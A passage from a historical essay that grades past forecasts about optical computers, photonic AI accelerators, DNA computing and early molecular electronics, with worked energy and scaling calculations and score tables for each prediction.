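The symmetric SEED, the version that mattered for computing, connects two of these devices, each lit by its own beam. Its state depends on which beam is brighter. If the beams start at 60 and 40 microwatts and both lose half their power on the way, they arrive at 30 and 20, and the switch still ends up in the correct state. Weak beams can set the state and stronger beams can then read it, so one switch can drive two others. Miller later credited only this device with meeting the requirements for large logic systems.

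The symmetric SEED still used much more energy than silicon. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices reported in 1991 that a commercial one took 2.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and 1 nanosecond to switch. A few years earlier, the National Academies had given a figure of 0.05 picojoules for a silicon microprocessor. At 100 megahertz, a square centimetre of silicon with 200,000 devices produced 1 watt of heat. The same number of SEEDs switching at the same rate would have produced 50 watts, not counting the power wasted in the lasers.

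Faster switching made this worse. Research devices could switch in 33 picoseconds, but each switch took 17 picojoules. A device running continuously at that speed would use about 0.5 watts. It would be 30 times as fast as the commercial version at its top speed, but would use 200 times as much power.

### Huang's processor

Alan Huang, who led optical computing research at Bell Labs, had been promoting the idea for years. In 1984 he wrote that the barriers were more "of imagination" than technological (quoted in Gaughan 2001, *Future Computing*). Many fellow scientists disagreed. According to *Time*, a third of the audience walked out of one of his lectures.

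His team demonstrated a working processor in late January 1990, after five years of development. Its lasers, lenses and prisms filled a tabletop. Copeland (1990) reported in *AT&T Launches Optical Processing Prototype* that the processor had four arrays of 32 symmetric SEEDs each. Beams carried the results from one array to the next, and masks between the arrays set the connections by blocking some of the beams.

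Copeland wrote that the processor could do simple addition and subtraction, but Time reported that it could only count and had no permanent memory. It ran at 1 megahertz, which Tech Monitor noted was slower than most personal computers. With 128 switches, it could perform at most 128 million switching operations a second, while a square centimetre of the silicon described by the National Academies could perform up to 20 trillion.

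Still, the demonstration passed signals correctly through several stages of optical gates, which few other optical schemes had managed. But the processor was hard to scale up, because a SEED can switch only as fast as light delivers the energy it needs. A 10-milliwatt laser shared among 32 switches gives each one about 0.3 milliwatts, enough to deliver 2.5 picojoules in 8 nanoseconds. Shared among the 2,048 switches of a commercial array, the same laser takes half a microsecond to deliver that energy to each switch, which limits the array to about 2 megahertz even if no light is lost. Bell Labs' status report, *Optical Digital Computers* (1990), says that gates had reached 2 gigahertz but that driving a large array at that speed would take too much laser power.

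### The forecasts for general computing

Huang told Copeland that "significant research" had to come before the prototype could lead to any commercial product. Newspapers and magazines made bolder claims. Time suggested that the device could lead to computers 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the best supercomputers, but gave no date. Huang himself gave a date, telling the Associated Press that supercomputers might contain more photonic than electronic components by 2000.

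Hyatt Gibbs, a physicist who studied optical switches, had allowed more time. In the April 1986 issue of *Optics & Photonics News*, he wrote that in twenty years the central processors of the fastest computers "may be filled with optical pulses rather than electrical pulses". He expected electronics to survive in the surrounding equipment. The processors of the fastest computers of 2006 were silicon chips, and optical fibre was used only in the surrounding equipment.

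Huang's deadline came first. In June 2000, Laser Focus World's *Optical Computing* reported that the only optical computers on sale were optical correlators, which find an object of a known shape in an image. A correlator shines a laser through the image and then through a computer-made filter representing the object, and a bright spot appears where the two match. A Canadian institute had recently started selling one that plugged into a personal computer. Correlators were useful for this narrow task, but the military had been using analogue optics for such work before Huang made his forecast, and the task has little to do with what a supercomputer does.

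Clock rates nearly reached the speed he predicted, and the speed of whole supercomputers grew even more. NEC's SX-3 of 1990 peaked at about 22 billion arithmetic operations a second, and IBM's ASCI White of 2000 peaked at about 12 trillion, more than 500 times as many. Much of that gain came from running 8,192 silicon processors at once. Parallel operation had been one of the main arguments for optical computers, but silicon computers could do it too.

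The Advisory Group on Electron Devices made a milder version of the same mistake about silicon. It expected the military to need a trillion operations a second within five to ten years, called this "a stretch" for electronics alone, and concluded that hybrids of optics and electronics would serve best. Intel's ASCI Red, which used only silicon processors, passed a trillion operations a second in December 1996. But it filled a room, and the group wanted a machine that would fit in an aircraft or a satellite. The group was right that purely optical switches were unlikely to become practical within five years.

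By 1994, researchers in the field were changing their minds. In *Optical computing*, Hinton, Soffer and colleagues (1994) wrote that the idea of an all-optical computer "has been largely abandoned" and that optics would instead carry information between electronic chips. They were introducing thirty papers from the field's own conference, so this was not an outsiders' view. Laboratory machines continued to appear. The journal index researchr lists a 1994 paper in the Proceedings of the IEEE by Jordan, Heuring and Feuerstein on the demonstration of an "all-optical, stored program, digital computer", but the machine did not lead to a product.

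### The forecasts for optical connections

Time also reported a more modest forecast by Huang, that about 30% of supercomputers would use optical interconnections by 1995. Whether this came true depends on what counts as an interconnection. Kahaner (1990), in *Optical Computing in Japan*, found that Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC had introduced optical cables between 1987 and 1989 to connect computers to their disks and other equipment. The cables carried up to 9 megabytes a second over as much as a kilometre, about eight times as far as electrical ones. If those cables count, the forecast described a technology that makers of large computers were already selling.

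Time's wording suggests a stricter meaning, because the forecast comes directly after Huang's view that manufacturers would soon replace the wiring inside their machines. On that reading, the forecast failed. Three of the main parallel supercomputers of 1995, the Cray T3D, the Intel Paragon and the IBM SP2, connected their processors with copper. In 1991 the Advisory Group on Electron Devices reported that some computers had fibre links of 300 megabits a second between their modules and boards, but that the cost of the optical parts was holding back faster links. In 1994 Hinton and colleagues still described dense optical links between boards as a proposal.

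Miller wrote in 2010 that optical connections had come into use between cabinets, and they are now standard there in large supercomputers and AI data centres. The forecast was therefore right about the technology but more than a decade too early.

Telephone exchanges looked like an even better prospect, since so many calls already arrived as light. Later in 1990, after the January demonstration, Tech Monitor wrote that AT&T was "believed to be close" to using optical processing in its network. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computing With the Speed of Light* reported in January 1991 that the company expected to install switches in the mid-1990s that would handle signals as photons. Miller's colleagues built an experimental switching system with more than 60,000 light beams, which Stanford University counts among the achievements of the SEED work, but the system stayed in the laboratory.

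The optical switches that telephone companies eventually bought worked differently. Around 2000, Lucent, an equipment maker spun off from AT&T, introduced one that steered beams with tiny tilting mirrors. Modern networks send each wavelength of light to its own destination without converting it to electricity, but according to Communications of the ACM, electrical signals control where the light goes. If routing whole wavelengths counts as optical switching, AT&T's forecast came true late. Electronic circuits still read the address on each packet of data and determine where to send it.

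Gordon Bell, a leading computer designer, thought in 1992 that switching for fibre networks would be the best use of optical computing, according to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. He expected optical switching to arrive perhaps a decade before an optical computer. He seems to have had the order right, but the gap has already lasted much longer than ten years.

### How well the sceptics did

The sceptics made two arguments, which have held up differently. The energy argument was about physics. Landauer (1997) restated it bluntly in *Fashions in Science and Technology*. He recalled that soon after the semiconductor laser appeared in 1962, researchers saw that one laser could quench the light of another, which would make very fast logic, but they also soon saw that the scheme was deficient in every other way. The idea came back in the 1980s with much publicity, and Landauer concluded that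 "the pessimistic and neglected earlier appraisals were right".

Nothing since 1997 has overturned that verdict for logic. Miller wrote in 2010 that nobody had yet presented a clear concept that met all the requirements, including energy. A physicist who had imagined an all-optical intelligence in a 2001 book wrote twenty years later, in Galileo Unbound's *Twenty Years at Light Speed*, that the optical computer seemed almost as far away as before.

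Landauer went too far, though, in writing that all the work of the 1980s "came to nothing". Miller says that optical logic research taught the field how much easier it is for light to compete with copper lines than with silicon devices. In the Advisory Group's example, a terminated electrical line, the kind used for fast signals, takes 2 volts across 50 ohms, or 80 milliwatts, however many bits it carries. An optical link has no line to charge and needs only enough light to operate the detector at the other end, so the energy per bit barely depends on distance. Tech Monitor reported that IBM's scientists had similarly concluded from their work in the 1960s that light was good for transmission and connections but for little else.

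Bernard Soffer of Hughes Aircraft made the economic argument, telling Time that retooling would make sense only if optical computers were "ten to 100 times better" than electronic ones. At the rate silicon clock speeds rose in the 1990s, a tenfold lead would have lasted about five years and a hundredfold lead about ten. Developing a product takes roughly that long, so Soffer's range looks reasonable and perhaps generous to optics.

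Fibre links became established even though their advantage was just short of Soffer's lower limit. The Japanese cables of the late 1980s reached eight times as far as copper ones, and a customer could install one without changing the processor, the software or the factory that made the chips. Soffer's threshold applies to replacing a whole computer, and the less a new technology requires people to replace, the smaller the advantage it needs.

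Joseph Goodman, a Stanford pioneer of the field who had taught Huang, gave Time the most cautious forecast: the first commercial general-purpose optical computer would appear "between the year 2000 and infinity, and it may be closer to infinity". Only a sale before 2000 could have proved him wrong, but his forecast did conflict with Huang's, which implied that such machines would be on sale by then.

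### Photonic AI processors

Neural networks revived the idea of computing with light because they mostly multiply and add, which light can do without one beam switching another. In the method Kahaner described in 1990, each input sets the brightness of a light source, and each weight in the network sets the transparency of one spot on a mask. Passing through a spot multiplies the light's brightness by the spot's transparency, and a detector adds up the light from a row of spots.

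For example, if the inputs are 3 and 5 and the mask has transparencies of 0.5 and 0.2 in the first row and 0.1 and 0.8 in the second, the first detector receives 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.5 and the second receives 3 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.3. All four multiplications happen in the time the light takes to cross the device. A Mitsubishi group had built a chip on this principle by 1990 and estimated that a version with 1,000 artificial neurons could process more than a trillion connections a second. Psaltis and Quio (1990), in *Optical Neural Networks*, conceded that neither optical nor neural computers yet offered competitive solutions to interesting problems.

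The main overhead is in the electronics, which have to turn every input into light and every result back into a digital number. A mask with N rows and N columns does N² multiplications for 2N conversions, so a 2 × 2 mask does one multiplication per conversion and a 64 × 64 mask does 32. Larger masks spread the overhead over more multiplications, but they also need more exact brightness levels, because the method is analogue and errors add up. The electronics between the network's layers therefore also restore the signal, which light can't easily do.

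Lightelligence and Lightmatter published results in Nature in April 2025. Lightelligence described an accelerator with more than 16,000 photonic components that multiplies 64 × 64 matrices at up to 1 gigahertz, with a delay of 3 nanoseconds per cycle. A companion electronic chip provides its logic, memory and control. Lightmatter's processor ran standard AI programs, including the language model BERT, with nearly the accuracy of electronic chips. The company reported that it performed 65.5 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light.

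Those figures work out to about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt. Nvidia's H100, an all-electronic AI chip that went on sale in 2022, is rated at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion per watt. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ and the H100's figure is a theoretical peak, but it suggests that the optical processor was no more efficient than a chip three years older. The electronics surrounding the optical components used nearly all of the processor's power, so any large saving would have to come from them.

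The developers of these chips mostly don't claim that the chips will replace ordinary processors. According to Scientific American's *Light-Powered Computers Brighten AI's Future*, an earlier chip by Nicholas Harris, who went on to found Lightmatter, was meant for specialised calculations, with a conventional computer doing the rest. *MIT's new photonic processor promises ultrafast AI computing* (2024) describes a chip that goes further and carries out all the main operations of a deep neural network optically, but it is a research device.

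Optical links have moved closer to the chip. UC Berkeley's *Engineers Demo First Processor that Uses Light for Ultrafast Communications* (2015) described a processor with more than 70 million transistors and 850 photonic components on one chip, made in an ordinary commercial chip factory. The transistors did all the computing, and the light only carried data. In March 2025, Nvidia announced network switches that put the optical converters in the same package as the switch chip, and claimed that this was 3.5 times as power-efficient as using separate plug-in converters. A team led by the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) has built a chip that corrects distorted optical signals before they are converted to electrical ones. CUHK reports a capacity of 1.6 terabits a second and a delay of under 60 picoseconds, though a little electronic processing improves the results over long distances.

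The clearest forecast whose deadline has not yet passed is also about links. Marvell, a chip company, agreed in December 2025 to buy Celestial AI, which develops optical connections between chips. Marvell said it expected the business to reach $1 billion in annual sales by the end of its 2029 fiscal year, in early 2029. Meeting that forecast would add to the success optics has had in links since the 1980s, but the logic would still be in silicon.

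### Scores

| Speaker and date | Claim | Horizon | Hedge | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, April 1986 | Optical pulses fill the central processors of the fastest computers | 2006 | "May", "could very well" | False |
| Garfinkel, July 1986 | Optical parts replace particular electronic ones, but nobody builds a fully optical computer | "Next few years" | "Probably" | True on time |
| Huang, to the Associated Press, 1990 | Supercomputers have more photonic than electronic parts and run 100 times faster | 2000 | "Could", "may" | False: the extra speed came from silicon |
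| Time, reporting Huang, 1990 | 30% of supercomputers use optical interconnections | 1995 | None | True late, if it means wiring inside the machine |
| Time, 1990 | Optical computers 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the best supercomputers | None | "Could" | Too vague to score |
| Goodman, 1990 | No commercial general-purpose optical computer before 2000, and perhaps never | 2000 | "May be closer to infinity" | True on time |
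| The Christian Science Monitor, on AT&T, 1991 | AT&T installs telephone switches that handle signals as photons | Mid-1990s | "Expects" | True late, for whole wavelengths only |
| The Christian Science Monitor, 1991 | Scientists never build a "true optical computer" | None | "Probably" | Too vague to score: Jordan and colleagues called their laboratory machine all-optical |
| Advisory Group on Electron Devices, 1991 | No practical all-optical switches of the bistable type | 1996 | "Probably" | True on time |
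| Advisory Group on Electron Devices, 1991 | Hybrid optical processors are the best way past a trillion operations a second | 2001 | None | False: silicon got there in 1996, though not in a compact machine |
| Bell, 1992 | Optical switching comes about a decade before an optical computer | None | "Perhaps" | Too vague to score |
| Marvell, December 2025 | Optical chip links reach sales of $1 billion a year | Early 2029 | "Expects" | Still open |

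## DNA computers: the forecasts of the 1990s

A DNA computer stores data in the order of the chemical units along DNA molecules and processes it by letting the molecules react. Superconductors and light were meant to provide faster switches. DNA reactions are slow, but a medium-sized test tube can hold about 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) molecules, and *Solving the 0/1 Knapsack Problem by a Biomolecular DNA Computer* counts each one as a small processor. The boldest claims of the 1990s came from multiplying the speed of one molecule by the number of molecules.

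### Adleman's experiment

Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, started DNA computing in November 1994 with a puzzle about seven cities and 14 one-way roads. The task, known as the Hamiltonian path problem, was to find a route from a given first city to a given last one that passes through every city exactly once. Several newspapers confused it with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route, but Adleman's roads had no lengths. For both problems, every known method takes exponentially longer in the worst case as the number of cities grows.

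A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, written as the letters A, C, G and T. A pairs with T, and C pairs with G, so a strand sticks to any other strand that carries the matching letters. In *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems*, Adleman (1994) gave each city a random name of 20 letters. The strand for a road consisted of the last ten letters of the city it left and the first ten of the city it entered. City 3, for example, was GCTATTCGAG CTTAAAGCTA, so the road from city 2 to city 3 ended in GCTATTCGAG, and the road from city 3 to city 4 began with CTTAAAGCTA. For each city between the first and the last, Adleman also made a splint, a strand whose letters paired with the city's whole name. City 3's splint stuck to both roads at once and held them end to end while an enzyme joined them.

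He mixed about 30 trillion copies of each road with the splints, and random routes of every sort formed at once. The rest of the experiment consisted of removing wrong ones:

1. He repeatedly copied the strands that began at the first city and ended at the last, until they far outnumbered the others.
2. He sorted the strands by length, by pulling them through a gel with an electric field, and kept those with 140 letters, which is seven cities.
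3. Some of these visited one city twice and missed another. He poured the strands over magnetic beads carrying the splint for city 1, washed away whatever didn't stick, and did the same for each city up to city 5.
4. He copied what was left. Some DNA remained, so a route existed, and the lengths of the copied fragments gave the order of the cities.

Adleman's experiment took about seven days of laboratory work, including a full day for the step that used beads. He noted that anyone could solve the puzzle by looking at the map. With the first and last cities fixed, the other five can come in only 120 orders.

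### The 10,000-supercomputer figure

Adleman counted each joining of two strands as one operation. By that count, his test tube had performed about 10¹⁴ operations, and he thought 10²⁰ was plausible with more DNA. The fastest supercomputers of 1994 performed about 10¹² operations a second, so he estimated that a larger joining step could be more than a thousand times faster.

Other writers gave higher figures. Fischetti wrote in *Digital soup* (1995) that 10¹⁸ DNA strands would have 10,000 times the power of the best supercomputers. Begley's *Computing is in Their Genes* put the figure at 100,000 times for an ounce of DNA. Kari's *From Micro-soft to Bio-soft* (1997) put it at 1,200,000 times, based on a later design by Adleman.

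Each figure is a number of strands divided by the time one operation takes. Ten thousand supercomputers would perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, so Fischetti's 10¹⁸ strands would each have to complete one operation every 100 seconds. Laboratory steps took much longer. Begley put the average at 30 minutes, a 1995 design for a code-breaking machine was based on 2.4 hours per step, and a graduate student working by hand might need a day.

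| Time per operation | Operations per second, 10¹⁸ strands | Equivalent in 1994 supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 10¹⁶ | 10,000 |
| 30 minutes | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 560 |
| 2.4 hours | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 120 |
| 1 day | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 12 |

DNA comes out ahead by this measure even at one operation a day, which is a reason to distrust the measure. One problem is that it omits most of the work. Fischetti wrote that Adleman's computation took about a second after a week of preparation, but Adleman spent most of that week removing wrong routes after the DNA strands had joined. Spread over seven days, 10¹⁴ operations come to about 165 million a second, or one six-thousandth of a supercomputer's speed.

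Most of the operations were also duplicates. Adleman used 10¹⁴ joinings to check 120 possible orders. A desktop computer of the time, at a million operations a second, could have checked them in about a millisecond.

The count also leaves out the time spent waiting for earlier steps to finish. In many calculations, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra strands don't save time. A thousand such steps at 30 minutes each take about three weeks, whether the tube holds one strand or 10¹⁸. Adleman admitted that multiplying two 100-digit numbers, which is easy for an electronic computer, would be "a daunting task" for DNA.

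### The weight of an exhaustive search

Adleman's method needs at least one strand for every candidate route. *On The Computational Power of DNA* (Boneh, Dunworth and colleagues, 1996) states that a problem with n cities could require up to n! strands (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). Fixing the first and last cities reduces this to (n − 2)!, which hardly helps.

If 25 cities have roads between every pair, and a route's first and last cities are fixed, the 23 cities in between can come in 23! orders, or 2.6 × 10²². At 20 DNA letters per city, the strand for each route has 500 letters. A letter weighs about 5.5 × 10⁻²² grams, so a strand weighs 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁹ grams, and one strand for every route weighs about 7 kilograms in total. This agrees with Fischetti, who reported that 25 cities would take kilograms of DNA and bathtubs of enzymes.

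| Cities | Possible orders | DNA needed, at one strand per order |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 120 | 10⁻¹⁷ grams |
| 20 | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 milligrams |
| 25 | 2.6 × 10²² | 7 kilograms |
| 30 | 3.0 × 10²⁹ | 100,000 tonnes |
| 41 | 2.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 1.5 times the mass of the Earth |

Juris Hartmanis, a founder of computational complexity theory, made this objection famous in 1995 with *On the Weight of Computations*. He calculated that the DNA for a 200-city problem would weigh more than the Earth. He was correct, and even fewer cities would be enough. If every pair of cities has a road, the DNA outweighs the Earth at 41 cities. If only two roads leave each city, the number of routes roughly doubles with each extra city, and the DNA outweighs the Earth at about 150.

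Mac Dónaill (1996), in *On the Scalability of Molecular Computational Solutions to NP Problems*, argued more generally that if the number of candidates doubles with each unit of problem size, 10ᵏ times as much DNA increases the solvable size by k ÷ log₁₀2, or about 3.3k. Ten times as much DNA adds about three units, and a trillion times as much adds about 40. He acknowledged that this was a worst case and that molecular computers might still outperform conventional ones on some problems. Thaddeus Beier had already written in a 1995 mailing list post, *Re: Directed Hamiltonian Path Problem*, that DNA makes the biggest solvable problem only "a little bit bigger", and that a 500-point problem would be too large even for vats of DNA the size of the Earth.

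Exhaustive search is impractical for large problems on silicon too, but an electronic computer can often use a faster method. Boneh and colleagues took 10²¹ strands, about 2⁷⁰, as the most anyone could use. Baum (1996) estimated that this many would fill a hot tub. One hard problem is to find the largest group of members in a network who are all connected to one another. The DNA method needs 2ⁿ strands for a network of n members, so it could handle at most about 70 members. The best conventional methods take about 2 to the power n/3 steps. For 70 members that is some 10 million steps, which would take about ten seconds on a 1994 desktop. Boneh and colleagues concluded that DNA had a chance only on problems, such as code-breaking, for which nobody knew a method much faster than trying everything.

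### The plan to break DES

Banks and the US government protected their data with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key. Nobody knew a much better attack than trying all 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. That many DNA strands would fit in a small bottle. Boneh, Lipton and Dunworth (1995) estimated in *Breaking DES Using a Molecular Computer* that someone with one message in both plain and encrypted form could find the key in about four months of work. In a later abstract, Boneh and colleagues added that an attacker who could choose the message might need only a day, after some preparation, and that the method would work on any cipher with a key of under 64 bits.

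In 1996 Adleman, Rothemund and colleagues described a robotic version of the DNA attack in *On Applying Molecular Computation To The Data Encryption Standard*. Each DNA strand would have 579 positions. A short "sticker" strand attached at a position would represent a 1, and a bare position would represent a 0. The robot would encrypt a known message under every key at once by repeatedly sorting the strands into tubes and adding stickers. It would then pick out the strand with the right result. The attack would take 6,719 steps, which would last 18 years at a day per step, nine months at an hour per step, five days at a minute per step, and two hours at a second per step.

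Errors mattered more than speed. If a fraction E of the strands goes wrong at each step, the fraction that gets through all 6,719 steps correctly is (1 − E)⁶⁷¹⁹, so the machine has to start with enough extra DNA to make up for the losses.

| Errors per step | Strands that finish correctly | DNA needed for a 63% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.7 grams |
| 0.01% | 51% | 1.4 grams |
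| 0.1% | 0.12% | 580 grams |
| 1% | 1 in 2 × 10²⁹ | More than 20 times the mass of the Earth |

Unlike silicon logic, the sticker machine had no signal restoration, so a strand that went into the wrong tube stayed there. Adleman and colleagues called their attack "entirely theoretical" and admitted that they had not achieved separations with error rates close to 0.01%. Christopher Dunworth, who helped design the 1995 attack, told Fischetti that a practical device would need about a thousand times fewer errors.

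In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours using silicon chips. Its purpose-built machine had about 1,800 of them and cost less than $250,000. Adleman's group had mentioned the possibility of such hardware. The journal version of the group's paper on the DNA attack, *On Applying Molecular Computation to the Data Encryption Standard* (1999), came out ten months later. By 2007 nobody had carried out the attack in a laboratory, and a proof of concept that year used 2-bit messages instead of 64-bit ones.

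Longer keys have since made the attack infeasible. DES's successor, AES, uses keys of at least 128 bits, and each added bit doubles the amount of DNA needed. Scaling up from the 0.7 grams for DES's 56-bit key gives about 3 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, more than half the mass of the Earth's atmosphere, even if no step ever fails.

### Who expected DNA to beat silicon

Adleman was more cautious than most of the people who wrote about him. In his 1994 paper, he wrote that it was "conceivable" that molecular computation might compete with electronics in the near term, but only on problems suited to massively parallel search. He wrote that "one can only speculate" about the long term. When critics in Science criticized how his method scaled in April 1995, he replied that it was "too early for either great optimism or pessimism", in a letter that Fischetti quotes.

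Other experts were cautious too. David Gifford of MIT saw great potential but said that DNA had so far solved "one toy problem of one type", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computing Genetically Takes Less Time, More Test Tubes* (June 1995). Even Fischetti, despite his figure of 10,000 supercomputers, wrote that any practical device was "decades away".

Begley was less careful, writing that Adleman's experiment took a week "instead of years for an electronic computer". This is wrong, because a person can solve the puzzle with a pencil. She also reported that Richard Lipton of Princeton, another designer of the DES attack, suspected "a few months of biological computing" could crack the cipher. In January 2000 The Christian Science Monitor wrote that a small DNA device at the University of Wisconsin "could hold the future of computers".

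Among researchers, Kari came closest to forecasting replacement, writing in 1997 that DNA computers "might well be the successors of electronic computers". She argued partly that nature already stores information in DNA and that living things compute, whereas electricity hardly seems a natural medium for either. This argument is weak because cells are good at what they need to do, which has never included fast arithmetic. Kari also listed many sources of error, including strands that fold up on themselves and DNA that sticks to the tube walls, but thought none of them clearly insurmountable.

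Technology Review's *Sands of Time* (2000) introduced a special issue on what might follow silicon. It covered DNA computing, quantum computing, biological computing and circuits made from synthetic molecules. The editor wrote that none was ready to be an all-purpose replacement and that one or more might never move beyond niche uses.

### The 20-variable problem of 2002

The field's largest search came in 2002, again from Adleman's laboratory. In *Solution of a 20-Variable 3-SAT Problem on a DNA Computer*, Braich, Chelyapov and colleagues looked for a way to set 20 variables to true or false that satisfied 24 conditions. The first condition, for example, was that variable 3 is false, variable 16 is false, or variable 18 is true. The team chose the conditions so that only one of the 2²⁰ possible settings (just over a million) satisfied them all. The previous record for a molecular computer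 was nine variables, or 512 settings.

Each setting was encoded in a DNA strand of 300 letters, with 15 letters for each variable's value. For each condition, the team filled a glass tube with gel containing short probes that caught only the strands satisfying it. An electric field moved the strands from one tube, heated to 65°C to release them, into the next, kept at 15°C. Strands that met the next condition stuck there, and the rest passed through into the waste. After 24 rounds of about four hours each, the remaining strands gave the correct answer. A computer performing a million checks a second would have needed about 25 seconds to test every setting against every condition.

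The team also estimated from the experiment that a correct strand had at least a 61% chance of surviving each round, or at least 87% on assumptions it thought more realistic. At 87%, about one correct strand in 27 survives 24 rounds, which was enough because the experiment started with nearly 300 million copies of each setting. Over the 6,719 steps of the DES attack, the same rate would leave one correct strand in 10⁴⁰⁶. The team estimated that its method could handle up to about 30 variables, or considerably more if it could copy the surviving strands along the way.

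DNA's energy advantage also looks doubtful once the equipment's energy use is included. Adleman's 1994 figure of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with 10⁹ for a supercomputer, covered only the chemical energy of joining strands. If the heating, cooling and electric field of the 2002 machine used 100 watts in total, it would have consumed about 35 million joules over 96 hours to perform at most 7 × 10¹⁵ strand-steps. That is at most about 200 million operations per joule, a fifth of the supercomputer's figure.

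Braich and colleagues wrote that without technical breakthroughs, optimism about a molecular computer that could compete with electronic ones on classical problems "is not warranted". News reports were more hopeful. Physics World wrote that the researchers believed DNA computers could outperform electronic ones in future. NASA JPL's *Using Nature's Toolbox, a DNA Computer Solves a Complex Problem* said the technology could "someday surpass" electronics in certain areas, though it also quoted Adleman saying that this would require a breakthrough in handling large biomolecules. The release compared the method to a car lot where every car has a valet who drives it away as soon as it fails one of the customer's conditions. It said that the time needed grows only slowly with the size of the problem, but did not mention that the number of valets doubles with each added variable.

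### From search problems to cells and storage

In the same release, Adleman also suggested using DNA computers to control chemical and biological systems, as electronic computers control machines. Most of the field went in that direction. Ellington Lab's *On molecular computation*, a 2010 post by a molecular biologist, called the original programme "a failed technology arc" that had seen great excitement and little follow-up. In his account, researchers realised that DNA would never challenge silicon at what silicon does well, and began to ask what DNA computation could do for living systems. He added that Erik Winfree of Caltech, a leader of the field since the 1990s, would probably see more continuity.

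Winfree's group made the change possible by developing a technique called strand displacement. A gate consists of two DNA strands bound together, with a short stretch of one exposed. An input strand attaches to the exposed stretch and gradually peels off the other strand, which can then act as the input to another gate. Because the input and output are the same kind of signal, as Miller required of optical logic, the gates can form long chains. Gangadharan and Raman report in *The art of molecular computing* that early circuits of this type also included amplification and feedback.

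These circuits are still very slow. Finding the square root of a four-digit number takes several hours, according to Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford, quoted in BBVA OpenMind's *Biological Computing of the Future, Thanks to DNA* (2024). But in a blood sample or a cell the inputs are already molecules, a few gates may be enough, and an answer within hours can be useful. *DNA droplets for intelligent and dynamical artificial cells* describes a DNA device from Ehud Shapiro's group that takes messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, as its input and releases a strand that acts as a drug. *Harnessing DNA computing and nanopore decoding for practical applications* covers circuits that detect microRNAs, short molecules that can be signs of disease. In 2023 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built DNA gates that a user can wire into 100 billion different circuits, and used them to identify RNA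 associated with kidney cancer. BBVA OpenMind still described DNA computing as a proof of concept in January 2024.

In 2025 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian of Caltech reported a DNA neural network that learns to classify 100-bit patterns from examples. Qian's group also demonstrated circuits that can be reset with heat and run again, which addresses an old complaint that DNA circuits work only once.

DNA data storage is closer to the market than DNA computing. An archive doesn't need fast switching or long chains of logic, and Adleman estimated that DNA could hold one bit per cubic nanometre, a trillion times as dense as videotape. Twist Bioscience, a maker of synthetic DNA, spun off its storage business in May 2025 as Atlas Data Storage, which announced an archiving service that December. *Emerging Approaches to DNA Data Storage* suggests that future hybrid machines might also process some of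 the data while it is still in DNA. Storage alone doesn't fulfil the forecasts of DNA computers.

### Scores

Few of these forecasts gave a timeframe. Fischetti's "decades away" means at least two decades, so the table lists 2015 as the end of that period.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Horizon | Hedge | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adleman, November 1994 | DNA competes with electronics on some hard search problems | "Near term" | "Conceivable", "might" | False, though he hardly promised it |
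| Begley, mid-1990s | An ounce of DNA is 100,000 times faster than supercomputers | None | "Could" | Too vague to score |
| Boneh and colleagues, May 1995 | A DNA computer finds a DES key in four months | None: a running time, but no date for the machine | "Estimate" | Too vague to score |
| Fischetti, 1995 | No practical DNA computer for decades | 2015 | None | True on time |
| Beier, November 1995 | Vats of DNA the size of the Earth can't solve 500-point problems | None | None | True so far |
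| Adleman and colleagues, 1996 | A tabletop machine breaks DES with about a gram of DNA | None | "Might", "entirely theoretical" | Too vague to score |
| Kari, 1997 | DNA computers succeed electronic ones | None | "Might well" | Too vague to score |
| The Christian Science Monitor, January 2000 | A DNA device holds the future of computers | None | "Could" | Too vague to score |
| Technology Review, May 2000 | At least one of four rivals to silicon, DNA among them, never gets beyond niches | None | "May" | True so far |
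| Physics World, March 2002 | DNA computers outperform electronic ones | "In future" | "Could" | Too vague to score |
| Adleman, in NASA JPL's release, March 2002 | DNA computers control chemical and biological systems | None | "Possible" | Too vague to score, though laboratory versions exist |
| Braich and colleagues, April 2002 | DNA won't compete with electronics on classical problems | None | Unless there are breakthroughs | True so far |

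## Molecular electronics and carbon nanotubes: the forecasts of the 2000s

Molecular electronics aimed to wire molecules into circuits, whereas DNA computers used molecules drifting in a test tube. A single molecule, or a small patch of identical ones, would serve as a diode, a switch or a memory cell. Carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, raised similar hopes at the same time. Researchers in both fields expected chemistry to produce much smaller and cheaper parts than a silicon factory could make.

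### A molecule between two electrodes

Arieh Aviram and Mark Ratner proposed the first electronic component made from a single molecule in 1974. Their molecule had a section that easily gives up electrons, a section that easily accepts them, and a bridge between the two. They predicted that, when placed between two electrodes, it would act as a diode, letting current through more easily in one direction than the other. Experiments have since confirmed the prediction, according to *Whence Molecular Electronics?* (2004), an article in Science.

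Reed and Tour (2000) explained in *Computing With Molecules* how a molecule can also act as a switch. Electrons in a molecule can have only certain energies, and each energy level corresponds to an orbital, a cloud spread over some of the atoms. If the orbitals overlap from one end of the molecule to the other, electrons flow along it. Twisting the molecule enough to break the overlap stops the current.

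Chemistry's main advantage was that a single reaction makes enormous numbers of identical molecules. If each molecule has sulphur atoms at its ends, which stick to gold, the molecules arrange themselves upright on a gold surface dipped into the beaker. A milligram of a typical switching molecule contains more than 10¹⁸ molecules, enough for 10¹⁵ switches of 1,000 molecules each.

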